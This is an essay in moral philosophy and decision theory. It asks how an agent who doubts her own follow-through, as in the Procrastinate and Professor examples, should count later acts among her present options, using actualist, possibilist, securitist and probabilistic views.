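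An actualist concludes that Suzy ought to start the partial cure. On this view, her duty depends on the fact that she would withhold the second shot of the complete cure, but not on the fact that she is going to withhold the first shot. Cohen and Timmerman stipulate that she has the same control over both shots at the start, and they see no moral reason to treat the two failures differently.

Goldman and Chappell defended this view by arguing that a person cannot now control what she will do later. Their defence does not cover cases where she can. Timmerman and Swenson report that the most popular forms of actualism now include a condition about what is currently under the agent's control, and they count Jackson's 2014 version as one of these forms.

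### Working backwards through a decision tree

Sophisticated choice is the counterpart of actualism in the theory of sequential decisions. A sophisticated chooser predicts her later choices and then picks the best present act given those predictions. She does this by backward induction, starting at the end of the decision tree and working towards the beginning.

Procrastinate's last choice comes next week, when writing the review is worth 10 and not writing it is worth 0. She asks which she will do. If she is sure she won't write it, she crosses out the branch where she does, so agreeing has a value of 0. She then moves back to Monday, compares that with the 6 she gets from declining, and declines. If she is unsure, she treats next week's choice as a chance event and replaces it with its expected value, 10q, where q is her probability of writing the review.

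Backward induction favours declining only if Procrastinate predicts her later choice from her record, and not from what will seem best to her next week. Suppose she assumes instead that she will do whatever is best when the time comes. Writing the review will then be better than not writing it, so she expects to write it, values agreeing at 10, and agrees. Goldman describes working backwards in this way for an ideal moral agent, someone who would do no wrong in any circumstances, and observes that the results are the acts that possibilists prescribe for everyone.

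Sophisticated choice leaves her with 6 when a course worth 10 was within her power. Defenders of resolute choice think that a rational agent can avoid this loss by keeping to a plan. The philosopher Isaac Levi and the economist Peter Hammond also disagreed about whether she can choose such a plan at the outset.

Levi (2012), in *Consequentialism and sequential choice*, considers a tree in which an agent first chooses between A and B. If she takes A, she will then choose between 1 and 2, and if she takes B, between 3 and 4. Levi counts two options at the first stage, A and B, rather than one for each of the four plans. Taking A ensures that she will face the choice between 1 and 2, but she does not make that choice by taking A, and at the first stage she can only predict how she will make it. By the same reasoning, Procrastinate has two options on Monday, "agree" and "decline". "Agree and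 review" is not a third option, because agreeing only brings her to a later choice about the review. Levi does not extend this treatment to the choice an agent is currently making, which he denies she can predict in Levi (2007), *Deliberation Does Crowd Out Prediction*.

Hammond assumes that only the consequences of behaviour should matter. He requires that the outcomes of rational behaviour in any decision tree depend only on which outcomes the agent could reach, not on the order in which she makes her choices. The same must hold for any part of the tree still ahead of her. It follows that evaluating whole plans at the start must lead to the same outcomes as choosing step by step. Hammond calls this condition "consequentialist normal form invariance" in *Consequentialism and Bayesian Rationality in Normal Form Games*.

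Suppose that on Monday Procrastinate could instead fill in a form with three boxes: agree and review, agree and not review, or decline. Her choice of box would settle everything, including what she did next week, so she would tick "agree and review" and get 10. She can reach the same outcomes in the original tree, so by Hammond's requirement she should get 10 there too, by agreeing on Monday and writing the review next week. The requirement is consistent with sophisticated choice if she will in fact write the review. If she won't, and she agrees on Monday because that plan was best on the form, she will get 0 in the tree.

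Arguments beyond Procrastinate's case also depend on the equivalence. Hammond uses his requirement, together with a continuity axiom, to argue that rational agents must maximize expected utility. According to an abstract of Levi's research project in the grants database Grantome, Levi set out to question such arguments' assumptions about which plans are feasible. If a person can't choose a plan on Monday, the fact that it is the best plan on the form doesn't show that she should begin it.

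The economist Mark Machina objected to Hammond's premise on other grounds, and *Betweenness Satisfying Preferences* (1990) quotes his objection. He argued that the premise is a version of separability for decisions made over time, and that opponents of expected utility already reject separability. Separability means, roughly, that an agent's ranking of the prospects she still faces does not depend on the risks she has already run. Machina's objection does not apply to Procrastinate's case, because her tree contains no chance events. Levi's objection applies directly, because the tree differs from the form only in that she can't make next week's choice on Monday.

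## Views that limit options to what you can settle now

Possibilists count any course of action Procrastinate is able to carry out over time as one of her options. Actualists treat her later choices as facts to plan around. Some philosophers take a position between the two and say that her options on Monday are only the things she can settle on Monday. Moral philosophers came to this view while trying to repair actualism, and decision theorists developed similar ones because they needed to specify the options of people who are unsure what they can do.

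### Two senses of "can"

The moral version relies on a distinction between two senses of "can", which Goldman drew in *Doing the Best One Can* (1978) and Cohen and Timmerman describe. The first is the step-by-step ability she had defined in 1976. In the second, stricter sense, a person can do a series of acts only if they can now form an intention to do all of them and that intention would cause them to do so. Goldman holds that obligations depend on the stricter sense.

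Suppose that Procrastinate would put off the review whatever she intended on Monday. In the step-by-step sense of "can", she can still agree and review (value 10), decline (6), or agree and not review (0). In the stricter sense, she can't agree and review, because intending to do so wouldn't get the review written. Her best option is therefore to agree and review if "can" has the step-by-step sense, and to decline if it has the stricter one.

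The stricter sense doesn't require an agent to treat all her bad intentions as fixed when she decides what to do. In *Acts, Attitudes, and Rational Control*, Portmore describes a Dr Singh who can cure her patient by injecting two drugs at once, one with each hand. Either drug alone would kill him, and if she injected neither, he would remain in pain and could no longer be cured. He once jilted her, and she is about to form the intention to kill him by injecting only the first drug. If we hold that intention fixed, she ought not to inject the first drug. But she could still form the intention to inject both, and if she did, she would carry it out. Portmore argues that we shouldn't hold her intention fixed when she has as much control over it as over the injection, and that she ought to inject the first drug because she ought to inject both.

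### Securitism

Securitism is the view that a person's options are the courses of action that her present intentions and attitudes would ensure. Portmore defends it, and in *What Are Our Options?* he calls such courses "scrupulously securable". Most securitists, like possibilists, rank complete courses of action that run to the end of a person's life, but they leave out those she can't secure now. On their view, she ought to follow the best remaining course, and so ought to do each act in it. Because there is only one ranking, Procrastinate avoids the two incompatible duties she had under simple actualism.

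In the first version of her case, Procrastinate is careless. If she agreed in her usual way, she would put the review off, but if she also resolved to write it on Thursday morning, she would write it. She won't make that resolution, but she could, so agreeing and reviewing is one of her options. It is worth 10, and she ought to agree, make the resolution and write the review. An actualist who compared only "agree" and "decline" would treat her failure to make the resolution as fixed and tell her to decline.

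In the second version, she could sincerely resolve on Monday to write on Thursday, but by Thursday she would have found something else to do. Nothing she could do or intend on Monday would produce the review, so she can secure only 6 or 0, and she ought to decline. If she agrees anyway, her options change on Thursday. She could then write the review by deciding to start, so she ought to write it.

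She won't write the review in either version, but in only one of them would something within her control on Monday change that. She can't tell which version she is in just from her record of finishing one review in five. She would also need to know how often she has finished when she made a firm plan.

### The objection that the weaker agent owes less

Cohen and Timmerman object that securitists still excuse people too easily. Alice would get drunk at her former partner's wedding, though she could easily attend and, once there, easily stay sober. Yet securitists deny that "attend and stay sober" is one of her options before the wedding, because no intention of hers would last through the evening. In the two versions of Procrastinate, securitism implies that the careless professor ought to help the student, but that the professor whose resolutions never last has no such duty, though her character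 is no better. In extreme cases, a securitist might have to say that someone ought to murder five people because he would otherwise murder six, even though he could refrain from killing anyone.

Jacob Ross raised another difficulty, the "nonratifiability problem". Suppose that if Alice declined the invitation, she would go home and play video games, which is worth 5, although she could work on her paper, which is worth 15. Going to the wedding would lead to an outcome worth −20. The best course she can secure in advance is to decline and play video games, so it is true in advance that she ought to play them. Once she is at home, she can secure 15 by deciding to work, so she then ought to work. Whatever she does in the meantime, the requirement to play will lapse before she can act on it.

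Cohen and Timmerman think this is a problem for securitism. If Alice were fully rational and foresaw the reversal, she could not now decide to play video games later, because she would know that she would then have decisive reason not to. Securitism would therefore require a decision that she can't make. A securitist might answer that Alice only needs to decline now, and that her playing video games later is predicted rather than required. Alice could follow that advice, but the securitist would have to give up the claim that she ought to do every act in the best course she can secure.

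Their own hybrid view combines two kinds of "ought", the possibilist's moral obligation and the practical "ought" that Timmerman describes. A person practically ought to follow the morally required course if she can now secure it. Otherwise, she should usually take the least bad course that she can now secure.

On the hybrid view, the careless professor ought to agree and review, both morally and practically. The professor whose resolutions never last is morally obliged to agree and review, but practically she ought to decline. This answers the complaint that she escapes her duty, and it still gives her practical guidance on Monday. But she gives the student the same answer as under securitism, and the moral "ought" affects only how we judge her. The practical advice also still includes the lesser murder, although the murder counts as morally wrong.

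### Hedden: options are decisions

The moral debate mostly assumes that we know what a person would do. A person who doesn't know this about herself needs a list of options that she can use anyway. Hedden sets three conditions on such a list, using the hiker Jane, who is in fact able to ford the raging creek but seriously doubts it:

- She must be able to do whatever is on the list. Advice to do the impossible is useless.
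- She must believe that she is able to do it. It would be strange to call Jane irrational for turning back when she has such doubts.
- The list must depend only on her beliefs and desires. Imagine a Twin Jane with exactly the same beliefs and desires, who faces her own creek and isn't able to cross it. If their options differed, one ought to cross and the other ought to turn back, and neither could tell which of them she was.

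A list of everything Jane is able to do fails the second and third conditions. A list of everything she believes she is able to do fails the first, because she may be mistaken. A list of what she knows she is able to do fails the third, because Twin Jane could share her belief without sharing her knowledge. Hedden concludes that a person's options are the decisions she can make now. Jane and her twin can both decide to ford the creek, whether or not they would get across, and the danger of being swept away counts against that decision.

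Hedden argues that decisions depend only on the mind, appealing to Bratman's view that people can decide to do anything unless they believe the decision would be ineffective. Treating options as decisions also takes into account the effects of deciding itself. Suppose someone believes that God punishes people who decide to skip church but not people who oversleep. Staying at home may look attractive to her because she would probably do it by oversleeping. But the option she has to consider is deciding to stay at home, which looks terrible because she believes God would punish her for it.

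When "agree and review" was one of Procrastinate's options, its value did not depend on q, the probability that she would follow through. "Decide to agree and review" does not include writing the review, so its value does depend on q. If q is 0.2, this decision is worth 2, and she should decide to decline. On Bratman's view, she can't even make the decision if she firmly believes that she wouldn't carry it out. In both cases, she has a single list of options, which gives a single answer.

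On Hedden's view, she can still be criticized. If her will really is weak, she may be irrational because her present decisions don't control her later conduct. If she believes without good evidence that it is weak, the fault is in her belief. But if she has good but misleading evidence that it is weak, she can decline, and so end up with less than she could have had, without being irrational.

### Koon: options depend on the world

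Even if options are decisions, which options a person has can depend on things outside her mind. Harry Frankfurt imagined a demon who watches a person's brain and will stop her if she is about to make a certain decision. She can't make that decision, though nothing in her beliefs or desires indicates this. Hedden replies that the demands of rationality don't apply to someone in that position.

Koon (2020), in *Options Must Be External*, tests this reply with a man who can decide to invest his savings, spend them on lottery tickets or jump into a woodchipper. A guardian angel would stop him from choosing the woodchipper but doesn't care about his finances. The man buys the tickets. He has surely acted foolishly, but Hedden's reply exempts him from criticism. Hedden later narrowed the exemption to cases where a demon would block the option that seems best to the person. Koon then replaces the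 angel with an imp who would block only the investment. The man would still be irrational if he passed over the tickets and chose the woodchipper.

The same paper also argues more generally that for any person at any moment, there could be someone in exactly the same mental state whom an unseen bus is about to kill. That second person has no time even to decide, so she has no options. If options depend only on mental states, the first person has none either, so nobody ever has any options. Hedden holds that an ideally rational agent would need no time to decide, but this doesn't help ordinary people, who do. Koon concludes that we should keep the condition that people are able to take their options, and give up the condition that options depend only on mental states.

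Without that condition, options need not be decisions. Koon proposes that they be combinations of very small movements. Each option specifies exactly what a person will do over the next short interval with every muscle or mental faculty she consciously controls. She gets a new set of options as soon as she can change any part of what she is doing. The list is enormous, but Koon thinks any complete list would be, since each way of moving also corresponds to a decision.

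### Pollock: nobody can be sure of acting

Pollock (2002), in *Rational Choice and Action Omnipotence*, keeps ordinary acts as options but changes how they are evaluated. The paper criticizes the assumption of "action omnipotence", that people can infallibly perform the acts they choose. Suppose you would enjoy a film more than a book, but you can get to the cinema only by bus, and there is an even chance of a bus strike. The chance of a strike should affect your choice, but the standard expected value of going to the film does not include it, just as the risk of failing to cross is left out in Jane's case.

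Pollock argues that every act can fail, so the standard theory cannot be repaired by applying it only to acts that cannot. Even wiggling a finger fails if the finger is paralysed. Deciding seems less likely to fail, but an addicted smoker may be unable to decide to stop, even if he can say that he has decided. Deciding also has effects that the act itself does not. Your decision to run for Congress might anger your wife even if she would come to enjoy the campaign, and her anger seems the wrong basis for judging the campaign.

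You may also be unable to try. If you watch someone burn a wooden block to ash, you can't try to paint it red, because nothing you did would count as trying. Since people always decide before they act, they can't be certain they will be able to try when the time comes. In a war game, for example, the enemy may destroy your aircraft before you can send it out.

Pollock's replacement takes account of both risks:

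Expected utility of A = P(can try A) × [EV(try A) − EV(nil | can try A)]

Here EV is the standard expected value, and "nil" means doing none of the alternatives. The subtraction is needed because some benefits would arrive anyway. Suppose you will get $10 whatever you do. A would bring you another $10, but you have only an even chance of being able to try it. B would certainly bring you another $1. Multiplying each total by the chance that you can try the option gives $10 for A and $11 for B, which wrongly favours B. Multiplying only the gains by those chances gives $5 for A and $1 for B.

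The last term also supposes that you can try A, so an act's value does not include the benefit of the luck that makes it possible. For example, if you had to win a $20 note before you could wave it, waving it would still gain you nothing. Pollock proves that this formula ranks acts in the same order as the standard expected values of corresponding conditional policies, where the policy for an act is to attempt it if an attempt turns out to be possible. On this account, choosing an act means adopting such a policy.

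### Schwarz: options without descriptions

Hedden reads David Lewis as holding that a person's options are whatever she is able to do. Schwarz argues in *What are our options? (again)* that this is a misreading. Lewis required options to be the most detailed things a person can make true, and together to cover every possibility. Suppose Bob presses a button that he suspects, correctly, is a light switch. "Turning on the light by pressing the button" is not an option by Lewis's definition, because a complete list would also have to include an option on which the button is not a light switch, and Bob can't bring that about. The definition excludes Jane's fording the creek for the same reason. But it also excludes plain "pressing the button", which isn't detailed enough, so Bob is left with no options.

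The example shows how the demands on a list of options pull against each other. Schwarz (2020), in *Objects of Choice*, sets them out more fully:

- *Ability*: some decision available to the agent would make the option true.
- *Cover*: for anything she could bring about, there is an option that would bring it about if she chose it.
- *Maximality*: no option is a vaguer version of another. If she can raise her left hand or her right, "raise a hand" is not a third option.
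- *Deliberational certainty*: she could rationally become certain of the option just by choosing it. Someone picking a wild berry that might be poisonous can't become certain in this way that she is eating a blueberry.

Schwarz takes an example from the philosopher Richard Jeffrey, in which an expert marksman can hold his rifle in thousands of slightly different ways. The marksman needs thousands of options to satisfy *Cover*, and he must be able to become certain of each one to satisfy *Deliberational certainty*, but he has no descriptions for them.

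One proposal is that the options are tryings or decisions. Schwarz thinks this is on the right track but doesn't solve the problem. The marksman doesn't know which of a thousand precise decisions he is making. People can't be completely certain about their decisions even when only two are possible. For example, someone at a junction might doubt that she has the willpower to decide to turn left.

Jeffrey proposed instead that an option is an assignment of probabilities to the acts one might perform. Choosing the berry is then a gamble, with some chance of eating a blueberry and some of eating a poisonous berry. Schwarz finds this insightful but asks where the probabilities come from. A robot that sends its motors the command to move left might have a 0.8 chance of moving and a 0.2 chance of staying put. If it learns that the floor may be slippery, the chances might change to 0.5 each. The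 robot needs a way to represent the command itself, so that it can learn what tends to follow it.

Schwarz's own account generalizes from the robot. Internal control states, which we ordinarily call decisions, connect a person's beliefs and desires to her behaviour. The model of her probabilities gives each state its own label, and these labels are her options. A label doesn't describe anything, so she can be certain which one she has chosen without being certain of any fact about the world. She learns from experience what usually happens after she chooses each label, and Jeffrey's gambles follow from what she has learned. In practice, ordinary descriptions such as "eat a berry" are good enough when the chance of failure wouldn't change the advice.

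Schwarz restricts the model to agents who have full control over which control state they enter, and concedes that it may also have to exclude people who merely suspect that they can't make a certain decision. This matters for people with weak wills, because the model applies to those who doubt that their decisions will last but may not apply to those who doubt that they can make them at all.

### Doubts about will and doubts about skill

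Most of these examples concern muscles, buses and rivers, while Procrastinate doubts her own willpower. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that people may also fail to follow through because they lack dexterity or can't yet comprehend what a later act involves. We can test whether this difference matters by comparing Procrastinate with a diligent colleague who would certainly work on the review but has only a 0.2 chance of understanding the paper well enough to help the student. If he agrees and fails, the student gets no offer.

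For Hedden, the two professors are in the same position on Monday. Deciding to agree and review is worth 2 to each of them, and each should decline. Schwarz's model gives the same result, since each has learned from experience that the review follows the decision about one time in five. Whether a professor lacks the will or the skill affects only how we might criticize them afterwards. A possibilist has to distinguish the two, because Procrastinate can write a good review whenever she chooses to, and so ought to agree, while the colleague can't produce one simply by choosing.

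Pollock's formula also treats Procrastinate and the colleague differently, perhaps by accident. The colleague will try and will probably fail, so trying is worth 2 to him. Procrastinate will be able to try next week, and if she tries she will succeed, so trying is worth 10 to her. The formula leaves out the risk that she never gets round to trying. Pollock seems content with this. He remarks that if you decide to go to the grocery store and other tasks keep distracting you, the distractions aren't relevant to whether you should go. But the risk of never trying is relevant to what Procrastinate should do, because the student is relying on her. The formula gives the right result for her only if "trying" begins when she says yes on Monday, in which case trying is worth 2 to her as well.

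On Koon's account, neither professor has "agree and review" as an option on Monday, because an option covers only the next short interval, and all either professor does in that interval is answer the student. But Koon allows that we can safely extend an option far into the future when the agent is resolute enough and her surroundings are stable enough. A reliable professor could then treat "agree and review" as a single option, but Procrastinate could not. A securitist makes a similar distinction by asking whether a resolution made on Monday would last.

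Even if "agree and review" is not one of Procrastinate's options on Monday, she can still take into account the chance that she will write the review. Suppose again that a finished review is worth 100, and that she believes so firmly in her own weakness that, on Bratman's view, she can't decide to write it. On Hedden's account, she can still decide to agree without deciding whether to write the review. If there is a 0.2 chance that she will write it after all, that decision is worth 20, and she should agree.

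## When doubts about your own reliability justify dropping an option

Even if Procrastinate can only agree or decline on Monday, she has to decide whether to weigh the chance that she will write the review or to ignore that possibility. The most promising argument for ignoring it starts from her uncertainty about q itself.

### How good the odds have to be

An agent who weighs the prediction agrees only if q is above 0.6, a threshold that depends on the values in the case. Let S be the value of agreeing and following through, F the value of agreeing and failing, and D the value of declining. Agreeing is worth qS + (1 − q)F, which is more than D only if:

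q > (D − F) / (S − F)

The numerator is what she loses by agreeing and then failing rather than declining, and the denominator is the difference in value between following through and failing once she has agreed.

Dropping the finished review from consideration has the same effect as setting q to 0. If a finished review were worth 100, the threshold would fall to 0.06. Someone who dropped that option when q was 0.2 would then decline and lose 14 in expected value.

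The threshold also falls as failure becomes less harmful. White imagines a man named Green who has committed a serious crime and is standing outside a police station, deciding whether to turn himself in. Green knows that if he went in, he would probably leave without confessing. White argues that going in could still have the higher expected value, because confessing is so important. Suppose, for illustration, that confessing is worth 10, staying outside 0, and going in but leaving without confessing −0.1. Green should then go in if his chance of confessing is above about 1%. If he dropped confession from his options, he would value going in at −0.1 and stay outside.

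White argues that even if Green's doubt keeps him from *intending* to confess, the reasons for confessing still bear on whether he should take the first step.

### Chances in place of facts

*Probabilism* bases its theory of moral obligation on the weighting rule. On this theory, a person ought to do whichever immediate act has the highest expected moral value, given the objective chances of what she would freely do afterwards. The paper's main example is a doctor, Stella, who can cure Bob with two shots but might withhold the second.

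Suppose the cure would be only slightly better than no treatment, and the first shot alone would kill Bob. Intuitively, Stella should give neither shot. Actualists would agree if she were going to withhold the second. Now suppose Bob will die tomorrow unless she cures him, so a botched treatment would do him little further harm. Intuitively, she should start, as possibilists say. Neither view gives the intuitive answer in both cases, but the weighting rule can, because the threshold is high in the first case and low in the second.

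The paper also argues that only chances are available for predicting later free acts. It draws on Helen Steward's idea that to act freely is to settle a question that was open until then. If it were already true that Stella would withhold the second shot, the question would be settled before she acted, and she would not be free. A later free act therefore always has a chance strictly between 0 and 1. If Stella has no chance of giving the second shot, she can't give it, so she has no obligation to give it. On this theory, a later act drops out of the calculation only when its chance is zero, because she is then unable to do it, while an act with a chance of 0.2, or even 0.01, stays in.

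This argument requires that determinism is false and that the future does not yet exist, and philosophers dispute both claims. The weighting rule doesn't depend on either. Even if it is already settled whether Procrastinate will write the review, she doesn't know on Monday whether she will, and she can use her own probability in place of the chance.

*Probabilism* also claims an advantage over possibilism, which can require an act that is certain to end in the worst outcome. Under probabilism, the required act only *might* end that way, but it can still be very likely to. If a finished review were worth 1,000 and q were 0.01, agreeing would have an expected value of 10, so Procrastinate ought to agree although she would almost certainly leave the student with no offer.

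### Uncertainty about q

Procrastinate has finished one of five reviews, but five attempts are weak evidence about an objective chance. Suppose she has just moved to a job with fewer committees. If committees caused her lapses, her probability of following through, q, is now 0.9, and if they didn't, it is still 0.2. She thinks these are equally likely, so she now has a second-order probability, a distribution over the possible values of q.

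Her average estimate of q is 0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.2, or 0.55. Agreeing is therefore worth 5.5, so she should decline. Someone certain that q was 0.55 would get the same result. The value of agreeing is linear in q, so averaging the two chances first gives the same answer as averaging the two values, 9 and 2. For a single choice with no further information to come, only the mean of q affects the decision.

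Leonard Savage, one of the founders of modern decision theory, made a general version of this point. He argued that any probability of a probability reduces to an ordinary probability by averaging over the cases, as Roush explains in *Knowledge of Our Own Beliefs* (2016). Savage was objecting to the attempt to represent vague opinions by assigning probabilities to probabilities.

The averaging relies on a rule that connects the two levels. Let R be the proposition that Procrastinate will write the review if she agrees. Supposing that the chance of R is x, her own credence in R should be x. For objective chances, philosophers call this the Principal Principle. Brian Skyrms discussed a related rule, which he named Miller's Principle, for connecting a person's credence with a probability at another level. When the other probability is the person's own credence, the rule becomes "Self-Respect":

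P(R | P(R) = x) = x

If an agent supposes that her credence in R is x, her credence in R under that supposition should be x. Roush reports that Skyrms seems to have regarded his version of this principle as a useful idealization and gave a counterexample to it.

Averaging also faces an objection from Paulina Sliwa and Sophie Horowitz, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Self-Doubt* describes. Someone may be sure that her confidence is too high without knowing how much lower it should be. Requiring her to adopt the average of the possibilities replaces that uncertainty with a precise number. Procrastinate has to give the student an answer, so losing the uncertainty does no harm in Monday's choice unless she could find out more before answering.

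### Correcting an inflated forecast

A person's prediction of what she will do may also be biased. On Monday, Procrastinate may feel 90 per cent sure that this time she will write the review. Roush's *Second Guessing* gives a rule for correcting such confidence. Suppose you saw a murder and are 95 per cent sure that John did it. You then learn that confident eyewitnesses are usually overconfident. This is evidence about how far to trust your own judgment, though it isn't new evidence about John.

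Roush's rule is that if you believe your credence in R is n, and you also believe that the objective probability of R when you have credence n is z, you should change your credence to z:

P_new(R) = P_old(R | P_old(R) = n and PR(R | P_old(R) = n) = z) = z

P is your own credence, and PR is the objective probability. If Procrastinate is 0.9 confident that she will finish a review, but has finished only one in five when she felt that confident, she should lower her credence to 0.2. The value of agreeing then falls from 9 to 2. She should also correct for underconfidence. If she is only 0.3 confident but finishes seven in ten when she feels that way, she should raise her credence to 0.7 and agree.

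Roush defends the rule by arguing that the Principal Principle conflicts with an unrestricted form of Self-Respect, which requires your credence to stay at n whatever else you believe about your reliability. You can't satisfy both when n and z differ, and Roush keeps the Principal Principle. She restricts Self-Respect to people who have no other relevant information about probabilities. Skyrms thought the counterexamples to the unrestricted form "scarce and peculiar", but Roush replies that experimental psychology shows they are common.

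Roush's examples concern judgments about the world, so applying this to promises extends them. The eyewitness's confidence has no effect on who committed the murder, but Procrastinate's confidence may affect whether she finishes the review.

It is also unclear how far Procrastinate's track record should override her other evidence. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy discusses a simpler rule, on which your credence should equal your expected reliability, estimated independently of your present conclusion. Suppose Anton and Ana draw opposite conclusions from the same evidence, and only Anton has reasoned well. Both then learn that people in their condition are right 60 per cent of the time. Under the simple rule, each should be 60 per cent confident, even though Anton reasoned better. Similarly, if Procrastinate looked only at her overall record, she would ignore a newly cleared week.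 Roush's rule is less crude because the estimate of reliability should draw on everything relevant that she knows about how she reached her forecast.

None of these corrections takes q to zero unless her reliability is zero. Roush observes that you can admit you are less than perfectly reliable without treating every view as equally likely. By the same reasoning, a record of one in five supports an estimate of about 0.2 and doesn't justify Procrastinate in rounding it down to zero. *Bayesian Re-Calibration* (Roush 2017) extends the rule to people who are unsure how reliable they are. If Procrastinate gives equal weight to 0.9 and 0.2, her estimate is again 0.55.

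### When the spread matters

Suppose Procrastinate can find out q before she answers the student, perhaps by checking how she has handled small deadlines since changing jobs. If q is 0.9, she agrees and expects 9. If it is 0.2, she declines and gets 6. Before she checks, these outcomes average 7.5, compared with 6 if she declines straight away. So checking is worthwhile as long as it reduces her payoff by less than 1.5.

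The gain comes from her uncertainty about q. If she were already certain that q was 0.55, she would have nothing to learn. Information about herself is valuable only if it could move her estimate of q across the threshold, so learning whether q was 0.52 or 0.58 would not help, because she would decline in either case.

She can also learn by trying. Suppose she will get two such requests, q is the same for both, and she will know how the first turned out before the second arrives. She agrees to the first as a test, although this is worth only 5.5. She has a 0.55 chance of finishing it. If she does, the evidence favours the higher value of q, and her average estimate rises to about 0.77, so she agrees to the second request and expects 7.73. If she fails, her estimate falls to about 0.28 and she declines the second request for 6. The total is:

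5.5 + 0.55 × 7.73 + 0.45 × 6 ≈ 12.45

Declining both times yields 12, and agreeing both times yields 11. Testing therefore loses her 0.5 on the first request and gains her 0.95 on the second, but someone who had dropped the option would never run the test.

These totals don't show that the first student faces a 45 per cent chance of getting no job offer, while the second student gets the benefit of the test. If the first student has a claim not to be used as an experiment, a gain of 0.45 may not justify the test.

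### Later decisions as things to predict

So far q has come from a record. Spohn (2012), in *Reversing 30 years of discussion*, models an agent who derives such predictions from her own later reasoning. An ordinary decision model shows her acts, other events and the causal links between them, but gives her acts no causes or probabilities. A "reflexive" model adds her decisions, each of which is a whole state of belief, desire and intention that leads to an act.

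Procrastinate's model would contain Monday's decision, her answer to the student, next week's decision, and her writing or not writing. To predict whether she will write, she asks what she is likely to believe and want next week, and what it would be rational to do in each of those states. Spohn assumes that on Monday she knows which decision situation she is in. To work out what to do, she removes Monday's decision from the model, along with the probabilities it implies for her present acts. Spohn thus keeps the core of his earlier case against giving probabilities to acts one is deciding on, but allows probabilities for later acts.

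The model fits Procrastinate awkwardly, because it gives zero probability to any act that would be irrational in the situation where she chooses it. Writing next week will be worth 10 and not writing 0, so if her values stay the same, q is 1 and she should agree. For q to be 0.2, she has to predict that her desires will probably change, which Spohn allows, or that she won't have rational control over what she does.

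Spohn comes closest to dropping an option when the conduct is outside the agent's rational control. Someone may be sure, because of his anxieties, that he won't hike through Devil's gorge. If he has no rational control over this, Spohn says, staying away is "just an occurrence to reckon with" and does not belong among the acts in his decision model. Spohn concedes that the boundary is not clear-cut. Procrastinate is a doubtful case because he has a vice rather than a compulsion.

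Even if the boundary between acts and occurrences were clear, an act reclassified as an occurrence would still have a probability. Procrastinate could treat her 0.2 chance of finishing the review as she would a 0.2 chance of rain.

In Spohn's account of deciding early, self-prediction also limits what an agent can decide now. A single decision can cover a whole course of action, but being decided means refusing to reconsider. In the toxin puzzle, an agent who decides before midnight to drink causes both the brain-scan result that wins the money and the later drinking, and Spohn concludes that this is the rational decision. But from her own point of view, an agent can't foresee two decisions about the same act, because if she expects to decide again later, she hasn't decided yet. So if Procrastinate expects to reopen the question on Thursday, she can't decide on Monday to agree and review.

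Spohn does not know what the general decision rule for such models should be and thinks nobody does. The rule would probably work backwards from the last decision while letting the agent settle several acts at once, which combines sophisticated and resolute choice. A forum post, *Reflexive decision theory is an unsolved problem*, likewise reports that no theory of this kind is generally accepted.

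An agent may also doubt which acts are open to her now. In *Decision Theory Without Luminosity*, Isaacs and Levinstein consider a woman whose credence in rain is one half, but who is only 50 per cent sure that this is her credence. She can bet that it isn't, winning $2 if she is right and losing $1 if she is wrong. The bet's ordinary expected value is 50 cents, but she is bound to lose because her credence is in fact one half. They propose calculating expected utility on the supposition that the agent's credences, values and available acts are what they actually are.

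Suppose Procrastinate is able to resolve on Monday to write on Thursday, but doubts that she can. On this proposal, the resolution is still one of her options. She may then be unable to tell what the theory recommends, though Isaacs and Levinstein reply that every decision theory is sometimes hard to follow. Mullen (2018) addresses the same kind of doubt by treating options as decisions in the form of counterfactuals. Procrastinate can't learn what q is from either proposal, because the review she might write next week is not an act available to her on Monday.

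### A case for dropping the option

The strongest argument for ignoring a remaining chance of success is a reconstruction. It combines Roush's premise that a person's confidence can be a poor guide to the facts with ordinary calculations about the value of information. The figures and the step from correcting a belief to dropping an option come from the reconstruction, not from Roush.

Suppose Procrastinate thinks there is only a 0.05 probability that q is 0.9, and that otherwise it is 0.2. Her average estimate is 0.235, so agreeing is worth 2.35 and she should decline. Keeping the option open can help her only if she might learn that q is 0.9. Even if she could find out without effort whether it is, she would change her answer only one time in twenty, and gain 3 when she did. Dropping the option therefore loses her at most 0.15 on average.

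That loss is small, and she could lose more by thinking it over. If an evening of looking through old deadlines leaves her worse off by more than 0.15, she does better to decline at once.

Keeping the option open may also do harm. The mood that makes her feel 90 per cent sure may make her believe that this request is the exception to her record, and then she won't apply Roush's correction when she most needs it. Each time she wrongly agrees when q is 0.2, she gets 2 instead of 6. If p is the probability that she makes this mistake when q is 0.2, the risk of it lowers her expected payoff by 0.95 × p × 4, or 3.8p. Once p is above about 0.04, this loss exceeds the 0.15 she would gain by recognizing every case in which q is 0.9, so she does better with a rule of declining, adopted in advance. How often people are over-optimistic in this way is an empirical question.

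This argument justifies the rule by weighing gains against losses, so its conclusion depends on the stakes. If a finished review were worth 100, agreeing would be worth 23.5 at her average estimate, and following the rule would leave her 17.5 worse off. She should therefore make an exception for any review worth more than about 25.5. The exception also has to be easy to recognize, or the optimism she is guarding against will lead her to make too many exceptions.

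### Predictions that confirm themselves

The rule is harder to defend if her forecast affects her conduct. Suppose that when Procrastinate expects to fail, she doesn't bother to keep Thursday free, and q is 0.2. If she agreed and kept Thursday free, q would be 0.7. On Monday she can decline for 6, agree in her usual way for 2, or agree and block out Thursday for 7. She should do the last. A long record of failures on crowded Thursdays would support the lower figure for q and make the rule look well founded, but if she treated 0.2 as a fixed fact about herself, she would never consider blocking out Thursday.

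Spohn's model helps explain the mistake. He remarks that predicting your later acts from your later decision situations is much like forming a conditional intention. If part of what determines q is up to Procrastinate on Monday, she can't infer q from her record as she might infer the chance of rain from a weather chart. Roush's correction faces the same difficulty. If lowering her confidence from 0.9 to 0.2 also made her try less hard, her chance of finishing could fall below 0.2, making the corrected forecast too high as well.

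A rule of always declining also prevents Procrastinate from gathering evidence that could overturn it. Her record stays at one in five even if her new job has made her reliable. This matters less when she is nearly sure that q is low. With a 0.05 probability that q is 0.9, a trial lowers her expected value by 3.65, and knowing q raises it by at most 0.15 on each later request. Even if one trial revealed q exactly, she would need at least 25 further requests to make up the loss. One trial reveals much less than that, and she would have to finish three reviews in a row before her average estimate of q rose above 0.6.

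She can get evidence about q at less risk from requests where failure does little harm. Suppose a colleague wants comments on a draft, and that comments are worth 10, a refusal 6 and a broken promise 5.5. The threshold is then about 0.11, so with an average estimate of 0.235 she should agree for the colleague's sake alone. If she handles drafts and job talks similarly, each attempt also improves her estimate of q. Her rule should therefore cover only requests like the student's, where a broken promise is much worse than a refusal.

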